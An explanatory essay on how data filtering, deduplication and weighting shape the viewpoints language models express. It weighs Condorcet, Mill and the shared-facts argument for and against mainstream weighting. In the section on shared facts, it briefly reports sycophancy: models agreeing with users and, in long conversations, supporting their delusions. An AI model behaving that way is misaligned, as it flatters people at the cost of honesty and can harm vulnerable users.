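# How the mix of viewpoints in training data shapes what language models say

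## How a language model takes up viewpoints from text

A large language model is a computer program that learns to generate text from a training corpus, which often contains trillions of words, mostly from the public web. The model's output on a disputed question depends partly on how often each opinion appears in the corpus. Developers change those frequencies when they choose, filter and repeat sources. *Mainstream weighting* means any choice of data that raises the share of common or established opinion above its share in the raw text. People disagree about whether such weighting makes models more dependable or merely narrower.

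### Learning by prediction

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. The model receives a stretch of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the document slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can estimate well which continuations are likely in a given context.

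Take a corpus in which 100 documents discuss some proposal: 70 hold view A, 25 hold view B and 5 hold view C. Suppose for simplicity that they all open with the same words, so that the opening gives no clue to what follows. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual continuation. Averaged over the documents, the penalty is

−(0.70 ln *q*<sub>A</sub> + 0.25 ln *q*<sub>B</sub> + 0.05 ln *q*<sub>C</sub>),

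where the *q*s are the model's probabilities for the three views. This reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the *q*s are exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A model that put 98 percent on A and 1 percent on each of the others would score about 1.40, nearly twice as bad. So pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in the text, and picking the winner every time costs it dearly.

Counting each A document twice makes the corpus behave as if it held 170 documents, with shares of about 82, 15 and 3 percent for A, B and C. B is still five times as common as C, but both have smaller shares than before, and the best prediction changes to match the new shares.

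Errors on rare views also add the least to the model's average penalty. If the model assigns C 1 percent instead of 5 and adds the difference to A, the average penalty rises by only about 0.04. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, training a statistical model for good average performance sacrifices performance in rare situations, which disadvantages small groups and anyone else with little representation in the training data.

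Real documents seldom open alike, though, and context can make a rare view likely. Suppose a phrase occurs in 60 percent of the C documents and 2 percent of the rest. After that phrase, the probability of C is about 61 percent, even though C makes up only 5 percent of the corpus. With the A documents counted twice, it drops to about 48 percent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, since continuing a forum thread well requires some model of the people arguing in it. In this comparison, a view found in 5 percent of documents belongs to one of the characters, and the right opening can still lead the model to write as that character.

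### Where developers change the proportions

The data mixture is the share of training that each source receives, which can differ a good deal from the source's share of the raw text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published an unusually complete account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models. Web pages supplied about 87 percent of the cleaned pool of text but 76 percent of what the model trained on. Mathematical web pages rose from under 0.4 percent of the pool to 2.6 percent of the training text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent of the training text.

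Website owners do some of the selection before a developer collects any text. They can use a file, robots.txt, to ask named crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares sites that a media-rating organisation classes as reputable news with sites that it classes as misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, against 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Compliance is voluntary, but if crawlers comply, these requests shift a corpus away from established opinion. The comparison covers only permissions, so the size of the effect on any actual corpus is unknown.

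Developers next filter the text. Ettinger and colleagues cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion using a list of banned addresses, a language check and simple rules about length, symbols and repetition. They later scored the remaining documents with a quality classifier, a small program that learns from examples to tell "good" text from ordinary text. Their good examples were mostly questions with answers and chat transcripts. Many other filters use Wikipedia, books and newswire as the model of good writing, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), which argues that quality filtering "necessarily implies a value judgment". The study tested a replica of the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on high-school newspapers. The filter scored newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas higher, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*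 (2024) reports. *AboutMe* (2024), which compares filters on websites whose owners describe themselves, traces part of the difference between filters to the reference text. A filter that uses news as its standard of quality favors people whose work resembles news.

Developers also adopt these judgments when they reuse public datasets. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model whose training mixture was about 80 percent web text, the developers relied on quality filters that came with existing public datasets. From one of these datasets, they kept only the pages that scored high for educational value, roughly a quarter of it.

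Blocklists are cruder because they remove any page from a listed address, or any text that contains a listed word, regardless of how the word is used.

Ettinger and colleagues found that 67 percent of their filtered web documents were exact duplicates of others. After they also removed near-copies, 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4 percent of the original number. Removing duplicates tends to cut text that many sites reprint, so it can reduce the most frequent view's share of the training data.

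Developers then put some repetition back, on purpose. In one case that Ettinger and colleagues illustrate, the bottom 40 percent of documents by quality score disappear and the top 5 percent appear seven times. The developers of *K2-V2* (2025), a model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, treated the number of copies on the web as a rough sign of quality. Documents with a few copies got a weight of 3, and the weight rose in steps to 10 for those with more than 1,000. That favours widely copied text over unique text, although far less than the raw web does. (The largest clusters of copies are mostly disclaimers and terms of service, so the popularity in question is often that of a legal department.)

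The table applies such steps to the running example. The assumptions are invented, and the shares are rounded.

| Step | Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the raw text alone | none | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Count every A document twice | none | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Drop the 40 lowest-scoring documents | 24 of them hold A, 12 hold B and 4 hold C | 77% | 22% | 2% |
| Remove copies | 31 of the A documents are the same article | 57% | 36% | 7% |
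| Remove copies, then give that article a weight of 5 | as above | 59% | 34% | 7% |

In the third row, C loses more than half its share because its holders write in a style that scores badly, though nobody has looked at what they think. Mainstream weighting usually arises this way, as a by-product. Ettinger and colleagues set their mixture by training many tiny models on different blends and choosing the blend with the lowest predicted error on a set of test tasks. This favoured science and software, without taking viewpoint into account. Still, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all the corpora they sampled.

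Most of this detail comes from developers who publish their methods. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports to see how developers filter harmful text. They found no mention of such filtering for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several others. A closed model could have an explicit setting for opinion without outsiders knowing.

The last point of control is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Ettinger and colleagues followed a common sequence, training the model first on example conversations to imitate, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by rewarding good responses to set tasks. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can produce. Post-training changes how the proportions in the corpus affect the model's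 answers. Given a neutral opening many times, a pretrained model should produce A, B and C in roughly their shares of the text. But an assistant trained on example answers that all decline to take sides will mostly decline too, and training on people's preferences can narrow its range of answers further.

### Three meanings of "mainstream"

"Mainstream" can mean the view most frequent in the text, the middle of a population's opinions, or the consensus of experts and institutions. In the running example, A is the most frequent view in the text. If the three views lie on a scale with B between the others, a survey might well find that the median person holds B, while specialists might agree on C. A request for "more mainstream" data is therefore ambiguous unless the person making it says which meaning they intend.

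How often a view appears in text differs from how common it is in the population because a few people do most of the writing. Pew Research Center's *Contending with the 80/20 rule when studying online behavior* gives the example of a sample in which half of all tweets are about the Eagles, but only 0.1 percent of the people have mentioned them. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, summarises research that describes the most outspoken users as a poor guide to the majority's political leanings and to how widely opinion varies. The Star's *Do online comments sections reflect public opinion?* (2025) reports that German and American researchers set up test groups on Reddit and saw small active groups dominate while most members stayed silent. This evidence is about social media. Newspapers and books also have few authors, but editors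 and publishers choose them, which skews the sample in a different direction.

Developers' methods for selecting and weighting training text correspond to different ideas of what mix of viewpoints it should contain. Weighting text by its number of copies makes the mix follow how often each viewpoint appears. Filtering with a classifier that uses Wikipedia and newswire as its standard tends to favor institutional viewpoints. Neither method uses survey data, so a corpus would be close to the middle of public opinion only by chance. The middle isn't neutral either, since a centrist position is itself an ideology, as Ceron and colleagues point out.

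### Four kinds of uncommon content

People who worry about losing rare text and people who want to remove it often have different kinds of text in mind. A minority group's perspective is how members of a small group see the world, as in a transgender patient's account of a clinic visit, and the opinions in it may be ordinary. An unpopular opinion is one that few people hold. It can still be moderate, like a compromise near the middle of the scale that both camps reject. An extreme opinion is far from the middle of some stated scale, though millions of people may hold it in a divided country. Niche knowledge is factual information that rarely appears in text, such as the treatment schedule for an uncommon disease, so it isn't a viewpoint.

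A filter aimed at one of these can easily catch another. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over web sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. This suggests that much of the flagged text was harmless, but the figure is not an error rate for a whole corpus, because there were only two annotators and the subset deliberately overrepresented disputed cases.

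Hostile text can pass the filters if it avoids the listed words. All four filters missed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model placed in a category that covers toxic content.

A group's text can also drop out of training data because of its dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds African American Language underrepresented in open corpora, and notes that one widely used blocklist removes it disproportionately. Filters do not always remove more text about the group one would expect. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the sexual-vocabulary list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A quality filter modelled on popular web pages removed far more of both, with a higher rate for men (44.6 percent) than for women (33.1 percent).

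Filtering can remove niche knowledge for reasons unrelated to people. One common rule discards pages in which letters make up too small a share of the characters, because such pages are usually garbage. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *CuraWeb* that this rule also discards pages full of formulas. The conventional set of rules kept 32.6 percent of their web documents. They kept 87.3 percent after loosening or dropping the rules that wrongly removed technical text and letting mathematics, science and code skip this stage. Much of the difference is probably ordinary pages, but it also includes rare technical ones.

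### Reliability, balance and viewpoint diversity

People who argue about mainstream weighting appeal to three qualities of a model's answers. Reliability is how often the model's factual statements are true and stay the same when a question is reworded. Balance is even treatment of the sides of a disputed question. Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions in the model's answers.

Suppose people ask about a rise in the minimum wage. One model could cite only accurate studies that found job losses. It would be reliable but unbalanced. Another could give supporters and opponents a paragraph each, in the same respectful tone, but back both with invented statistics, which would make its answer balanced but unreliable. A third could give 100 people one-sided answers, with 70 for the rise, 25 against it and 5 for abolishing minimum wages. Its answers would be diverse as a group, but none would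 be balanced.

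## The case for giving mainstream opinion more weight

People who favour giving mainstream opinion more weight expect it to make models more accurate, to cancel out the errors of individual writers, and to give political opponents a common set of facts. These arguments use "mainstream" in different senses. Accuracy depends on which facts the text repeats most often. Cancelling out errors depends on the majority or the middle of many judgements, and a common set of facts depends on the consensus of experts and institutions. A data mixture that helps with one of these aims may therefore not help with the others.

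### Repetition and factual accuracy

Language models learn a fact better when more documents contain it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this in the large models of the time. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only 60 percent of the 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand held even part of the information the question needed.

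The number of relevant training documents seems to cause much of the difference in the models' accuracy between questions. Rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human readers who could consult the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, where the models did worst. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had supported. It hardly changed on questions with few documents, because the first model had already done badly on those.

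Both the models and the remedies have advanced since then. Kandpal and colleagues already found that retrieval, in which a system fetches documents before it answers, makes a model less dependent on its training data. And a model that gives fewer correct answers about a subject doesn't necessarily give more false ones. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) compared questions about popular and obscure subjects and found that accuracy fell with obscurity for both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. But GPT-4's rate of false answers also fell, while Llama 2's rose, probably because GPT-4 more often detected that it lacked the answer.

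*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links rare facts to false statements mathematically. The argument is about "arbitrary facts", which have one correct answer and no pattern for working it out. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next person's.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only that once. The share of such one-off facts, here 20 percent, is the *singleton rate*. According to a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. So if further birthday questions come from the same source as the statements, about 20 percent of them will concern people the corpus never mentions. The model could answer "I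 don't know" to these questions, but pretraining rewards it for matching the text, which in this example always gives a date. So it guesses, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

In the general version, with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and it is usually small after pretraining. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and a *δ* of zero, the model must answer at least 18 percent of the questions incorrectly, even if the corpus contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this bound, without separate questions or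 "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The theorem doesn't justify repeating common material and dropping rare material. If a developer counts every document twice, no birthday appears only once and the singleton rate falls to zero, but the corpus still contains nothing about the people missing from it. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws, and deliberate copying breaks that assumption. Repetition can help a model remember a fact that the corpus contains, as Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest, but it can't supply one that the corpus lacks. Dropping obscure people would also lower the singleton rate, but it would reduce errors only if users stopped asking about them. The gain in reliability is therefore limited to the facts that most people ask about.

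The result also doesn't carry over to opinions, because opinions follow patterns, and an opinion on rent control isn't one correct answer among 364 wrong ones. Someone who has read a lot of libertarian writing can make a decent guess at a libertarian's view of a new tax, and a model may likewise be able to state a position that it has rarely or never seen. But facts about who holds a position, such as how a small church voted at a particular synod, can be close to arbitrary, and a model that has read about the vote once or not at all may well invent the answer. In the running example, the theorem is therefore a reason to distrust what the model says about view C's founders, dates and texts, but not a reason to expect a garbled account of the view itself.

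Critics of the reliability argument point out that common statements can be false. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models reproduce errors in their training data. If 70 documents repeat a misconception and 5 correct it, giving extra weight to the 70 makes the model worse. Supporters can reply that they want more weight for what experts have established, however often it appears, and that post-training can remove some popular errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is a good reply, but it defends favoring the expert view rather than the most frequent one, and that may require giving more weight to less frequent text.

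Developers can also make models more reliable without changing the mix of viewpoints. The lower bound applies to models that match the frequencies in their training text, and a finished assistant doesn't have to. It could answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 90 percent.

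### When many judgements beat one

The second argument is that a corpus is like a very large jury. Each writer has some information and makes some mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the majority can be right far more often than individual writers are.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic version of this argument in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each juror picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, with a probability approaching 1. If *p* is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

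Take 11 judges who are each right with probability 0.6. A correct majority needs at least six correct votes, so its probability is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of

C(11, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−*k*</sup>,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. The sum is about 0.75. For judges who are right with probability 0.4, it is about 0.25. The table extends the calculation to other juries.

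| Independent judges | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 74% | under 0.1% |

Web corpora contain many more than 1,001 writers, so on this model even slightly informed writers would settle most factual questions. Suppose the 100 documents in the running example answer a yes-or-no question. The 70 A documents say yes, and the B and C documents say no for different reasons. Suppose also that the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand and each document has a 0.6 probability of being right. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. With 70 yeses and 30 noes, the odds are 1.5<sup>40</sup>, or about 11 million to 1. A language model that gave the two answers equal space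 would be treating a nearly settled question as open.

That huge number depends on the documents being independent, and web documents often aren't. If 31 of the A documents reprint the same article, only 40 separate judgements favour yes, against 30 for no. The odds drop to 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, which still favours the majority but no longer overwhelmingly.

Reprints similarly make the jury of 11 less accurate. If five of the documents are copies of one article and the other six are independent, the majority is right about 62 percent of the time, barely better than one judge. Discarding four of the five copies leaves seven independent documents, and their majority is right about 71 percent of the time.

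This is an argument for removing duplicates before anyone treats frequency as evidence. Ettinger and colleagues found that two thirds of their filtered web documents were exact copies, which suggests that removing duplicates can make a large difference. The rule behind *K2-V2* partly reverses this correction by giving widely copied documents up to ten times the weight. The rule has some merit, though, because people choose what to copy. The number of reprints is evidence about an article's truth if each editor who reprints it has checked it, but not if the reprinting is automatic or if publishers choose the article because it is cheap or attracts readers. Someone who knows only the number of copies can't tell which of these happened.

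Writers can also share errors without copying each other's words, for example by relying on the same press release or learning the same mistake at school. Software that looks for matching text won't find this kind of dependence. If the errors in any two documents' estimates have a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million documents removes only about as much error as averaging 10 independent ones. Even separately collected corpora can be very similar. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Some of this agreement must arise because every corpus covers famous subjects more heavily, so the correlations don't measure copying. But they suggest that adding another general corpus brings in few facts that the others lack.

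The other assumption, that judges do better than chance, is hard to check. On a question about which most people share a misconception, *p* is below one half, and a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. Vote counts alone can't show which questions these are. That takes outside evidence about who tends to be right, and with such evidence it makes sense to weight the judges by it. An expert who is right 80 percent of the time is about as reliable as a majority vote of 17 independent laypeople who are each right 60 percent of the time. Wikipedia's rule of due weight applies this idea by giving a view attention in proportion to its support in reliable sources.

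Many disputes have no correct answer for a majority to find. Condorcet's reasoning can apply to whether closing a city centre to cars would hurt its shops, because that is a factual question, but whether quieter streets would be worth some lost trade depends on what people value. A majority view on the second question shows what people want, or at least what people who write want, but it is not comparable evidence that the minority is mistaken.

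Supporters can still defend the middle of opinion because a few extreme voices can't move it far. Suppose 100 documents each propose an hourly minimum wage, with 70 proposing $15, 25 proposing $10 and 5 proposing $100. The mean is $18, although 95 of the proposals are for $15 or less. The median, the middle value when the proposals are put in order, is $15. If the five highest proposals rise to $1,000, the mean jumps to $63 but the median stays at $15. Each proposal affects the mean in proportion to its distance from the rest, but it affects the median only by being above or below it. Outliers could move the median to any value only if they made up more than half of the sample.

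When there are no outliers, the median is somewhat less precise than the mean. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of 100 estimates is about as precise as the mean of 64. The more serious weakness is that the median resists extreme values but not large numbers of documents. Anyone who can add 96 documents with a figure of $100 to the example moves the median to $100. A state can try to exploit this by flooding the web with propaganda. The median also treats five outliers the same way whether they are cranks or the only specialists in the sample. Finally, it requires answers that can be placed on a scale, so it can't be used to choose among three rival designs for a bridge.

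A pretrained model matches the proportions in its text rather than calculating a median, so it will sometimes propose $100. Giving the $15 documents extra weight only makes that rarer. If developers want the model to give the middle view, they have to train it to do so, most obviously in post-training. The robustness of the median is therefore a reason to have the model answer with the middle view, but a much weaker reason to change the corpus, where the less common proposals may still help the model explain what people disagree about.

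### A shared set of facts

The arguments so far concern whether a model's answers are right. Other arguments for mainstream models focus more on what happens when millions of people consult them. Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into *diverging* ones, which split a population's sense of reality, and *converging* ones, which draw it together. The printing press was diverging because it spread Protestant ideas faster than earlier heretics could have spread theirs, and let readers compare texts and notice contradictions. Social media is the modern example, since its algorithms show each user a different picture of the world.

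His main example of a converging technology is American network television. From the 1950s to the 1990s, most viewers could choose from three national broadcasters, and in the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, a network had little to gain by being different. All three relied heavily on officials and other prominent people and stayed within a narrow range of views.

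Matthews expects language models to have a similar effect. A model behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context, and competing models learn from very similar text. Matthews describes how, after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users on X asked Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the discussion. According to Matthews, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers. This is a single incident, and he calls his theory provisional, but it shows the mechanism well. People who disagreed about a video asked the same model, and it didn't adjust its answer to suit its owner's political allies.

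The philosopher Dan Williams takes the idea further in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). The columnist Chris Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes its central claim, that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts and other gatekeepers to the public. In his view, this helped populism by exposing voters to widely held ideas that elites had marginalised, rather than by brainwashing them with fake news. He argues that language models have the opposite effect, which he calls "technocratising".

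He gives an economic reason. AI companies hope to make enormous profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everybody, and a partisan or unreliable product is poorly suited to that plan. False and dangerous answers also expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation. A social media company, by comparison, earns money when people stay on the platform, whether or not what they read there is true.

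Williams also thinks models can convey expert opinion better than human experts can. A model can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism with one person, respond to that person's particular doubts and keep going without getting tired or irritated. It is usually polite, whereas experts who try to educate the public can come across as condescending, and Williams says they sometimes mean to. According to the news site Hvylya, he compares the result to an old proposal by the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for anyone to understand first-hand, and wanted "intelligence bureaus" to assemble the facts for citizens and policymakers.

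The shared-facts argument requires only that people who disagree about immigration, for instance, can start from the same crime figures. Models don't have to be neutral on every moral question. The case for giving expert consensus more weight is strongest on factual questions like these, because without a common source people often have no agreed facts at all, and then they can't have much of an argument about anything else.

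Matthews himself gives the main warning, which also comes from network television. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Matthews writes that the networks did bring viewers together, but around "an inherently limited and slanted consensus". Viewers who trusted CBS in 1961 got much the same facts as their neighbours, but they also got a standard of impartiality that counted support for the Freedom Riders as bias.

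Matthews partly answers this by pointing out that Smith's opinions had become acceptable on television a few years later, because the country and the newsrooms had changed. A consensus can correct itself, but this one did so only after people outside it had pressed their case for years, which is a reason to keep their arguments available. A better answer for language models is that users can question them. Anyone can ask a chatbot how a Freedom Rider would tell the story, which viewers of the evening news couldn't do. This helps only if the model can answer faithfully and the user thinks to ask.

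Roper raises a separate worry about ownership. He argues that the shift to language models replaces media owners with AI companies, which have even less interest in challenging the powerful. He also doubts that models always express expert consensus, since they also absorb popular prejudices from their training data. His most concrete example is Google's test of a feature that rewrites news publishers' headlines. Such a feature changes the evidence, and readers may not notice. The Grok episode counts against the simplest form of the ownership worry, that a model always repeats its owner's opinions. But Grok also once called itself "MechaHitler", as Matthews notes, so similar pretraining text doesn't guarantee sensible answers.

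Models may not bring people together. Matthews's own biggest doubt is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In the worst cases, a long conversation ends with the model supporting the user's delusions. He thinks this happens to a minority of users and that companies have financial reasons to prevent it, but he admits it may be more common than he believes. Guests on the podcast *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) raise a broader version of the problem, in which AI systems fit their account of reality to each user and deepen polarisation. If that happens, a more mainstream corpus won't help much, because the divergence comes from the conversation and not from the training text. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reports that John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* has tried to test with survey data whether chatbots moderate opinion.

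Expert opinion might also spread while experts lose authority. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power". He recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered a critic in a television debate by pointing out that he was a doctor and a scientist. Page's forecast is compatible with Williams's, because a patient who can ask a model what the trials found has less need to defer to a famous doctor and so may end up closer to the medical consensus.

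The consensus that reaches the patient would still come from models trained on much the same text. If four chatbots agree about a drug, the reason may be that the evidence is good, or that they were all trained on the same mistaken articles. Matthews treats the models' similarity as a strength because it gives people common ground, but it also means that four matching answers may be little better than one as evidence that a claim is true.

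## The case for protecting minority and dissenting views

In 1961, support for the Freedom Riders was outside the consensus on the evening news, but few newsrooms today would call that support biased. People who want to protect minority views in training data have cases like this in mind. They argue that common opinion is often mistaken or incomplete, and that nobody can correct it if the objections are missing from the text. Some add that giving mainstream views more weight is unfair to people who are already underrepresented in written sources.

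### Mill's grounds for hearing unpopular opinion

The classic defence of unpopular opinion is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill, an English philosopher, thought it wrong to silence an opinion even if only one person holds it, because this mainly harms the people who never get to hear it. If the opinion is true, they miss a chance to correct a mistake, and if it is false, they understand the truth less well because they have never seen it challenged.

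Mill starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Anyone who suppresses an opinion as false assumes that he can't be wrong about it. One objection is that governments act on uncertain beliefs whenever they levy a tax or go to war, and nobody wants them to stop. Mill replies that people may act on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but they can't then use it to justify preventing further attempts.

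Mill's argument fits a debate better than a training corpus. Leaving a document out of the corpus doesn't silence its writer, because the document stays on the web. Developers also have to leave out most text for ordinary reasons. Ettinger and colleagues discarded more than 200 billion web documents in their first round of filtering, without claiming to be infallible about each one. Mill's point applies more clearly when developers remove a view because they judge it false, especially if many people then consult the model instead of searching the web.

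An objection also has a different effect in a corpus than in a debate. In a debate, one articulate dissenter can be enough, since the others hear her, answer her and may change their minds. Pretraining has no such exchange. The model learns to predict both the claim and the objection, and new pages that repeat a claim refuted in 1990 still train the model to predict it. A single dissenting document may also have little effect, as Kandpal and colleagues' results for rare facts suggest. Opinions are easier to reconstruct than facts, but a corpus probably still needs a fair amount of dissent, ideally with the replies to it, for that dissent to affect a model the way Mill's lone dissenter can affect a debate.

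Mill thought that in the most common kind of dispute, each side has part of the truth. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill judged that current opinion was closer to the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error, but that Rousseau had noticed truths it missed, such as the worth of a simple life and the damage that an artificial society does to people's characters. This argument applies well to training data, because a filter that scored whole documents for accuracy would discard Rousseau's work, including those truths.

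Mill even says that on the great open questions, such as liberty against discipline, the opinion currently in the minority deserves encouragement because it represents neglected interests. In a corpus, that would mean giving it more than its share of the text. Extra weight doesn't have to be equal weight, so this can avoid the usual objection of false balance, which means presenting a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one. If a developer counts the five C documents in the running example twice, the shares become about 67, 24 and 10 percent. C's share nearly doubles, and A's falls by only about three points.

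The objection is stronger on factual questions. A pretrained model would now assert C about twice as often, and if C is a false claim about vaccines, the change has produced more misinformation. The open questions Mill lists are mostly about how to weigh one good against another, such as property against equality. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as people learned more. He would still have listened to someone who believed the earth is flat, but he gives no reason to promote that view.

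His remaining grounds concern beliefs that are entirely true. Without opposition, he argues, people come to hold a true belief as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. He thought this had happened to most Christians of his day, who sincerely repeated that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their class. This is a claim about human psychology with no obvious counterpart in pretraining, since a lack of opposition doesn't weaken a model's grasp of the multiplication table.

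The people who use a model do have human psychology, though. Mill regretted that education had lost the Socratic dialogue and the medieval disputation, and he wanted a new device that would make the difficulties of a question as vivid as if a committed opponent were pressing them. A chatbot could be that device, but it would need suitable documents to learn from. Mill insisted that people should hear an opinion from those who believe it, because a teacher's summary followed by a refutation doesn't do it justice. Mainstream text presents many minority opinions in just this way, as summaries followed by refutations. If all five C documents disappeared from the example, some A documents would still mention C to dismiss it. A model asked to argue for C would then rely mostly on what C's opponents say about it.

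Harmful content is the hardest case for this position. Mill's grounds offer little protection to content that isn't opinion, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which are niche knowledge, or a string of slurs, which gives no reasons. But they do cover a reasoned essay in favour of racial hierarchy. Mill refused to make an exception for opinions called immoral because he thought this was where societies had made their worst mistakes, as when an Athenian court put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young. In the next chapter of *On Liberty*, however, Mill allows the state to punish someone who tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, although he thinks the press should be free to print the same claim.

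The harm in that example depends on the setting, and this favours controlling how a language model uses a hateful text over removing the text entirely. Mill describes a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church, which let its clergy read heretical books to answer them but kept the books from the laity. He disliked it because it gave the clergy a better education without more freedom. A developer does something comparable by training a model on extremist writing and then training it to explain and rebut that writing without promoting it. This compromise is less open than Mill wanted, but it keeps the arguments available to people who want to examine them.

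### Moral error and models of past text

Mill observed that every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. Slavery is the standard example. For centuries, most published opinion in many societies accepted it, so a language model fitted to that text would have learned to defend it. Giving more weight to institutions wouldn't have solved the problem, since courts, churches and legislatures defended slavery too. Present-day opinion may well include comparable mistakes, and counting how many people agree can't reveal which ones they are. On such questions, Condorcet's theorem counts against the majority. (This assumes that moral questions have correct answers, or at least that later generations were better placed to judge.)

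Researchers can now test part of this argument with models trained only on text from before a chosen date. Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is a poor test because the model may bring in present-day knowledge and norms, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens warn in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report that their Ranke-4B models reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements more reliably than prompting does. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on English text from before 1931. It warns that the model reflects the culture and values of its sources and can offend users. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender,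 ethnicity and hierarchy.

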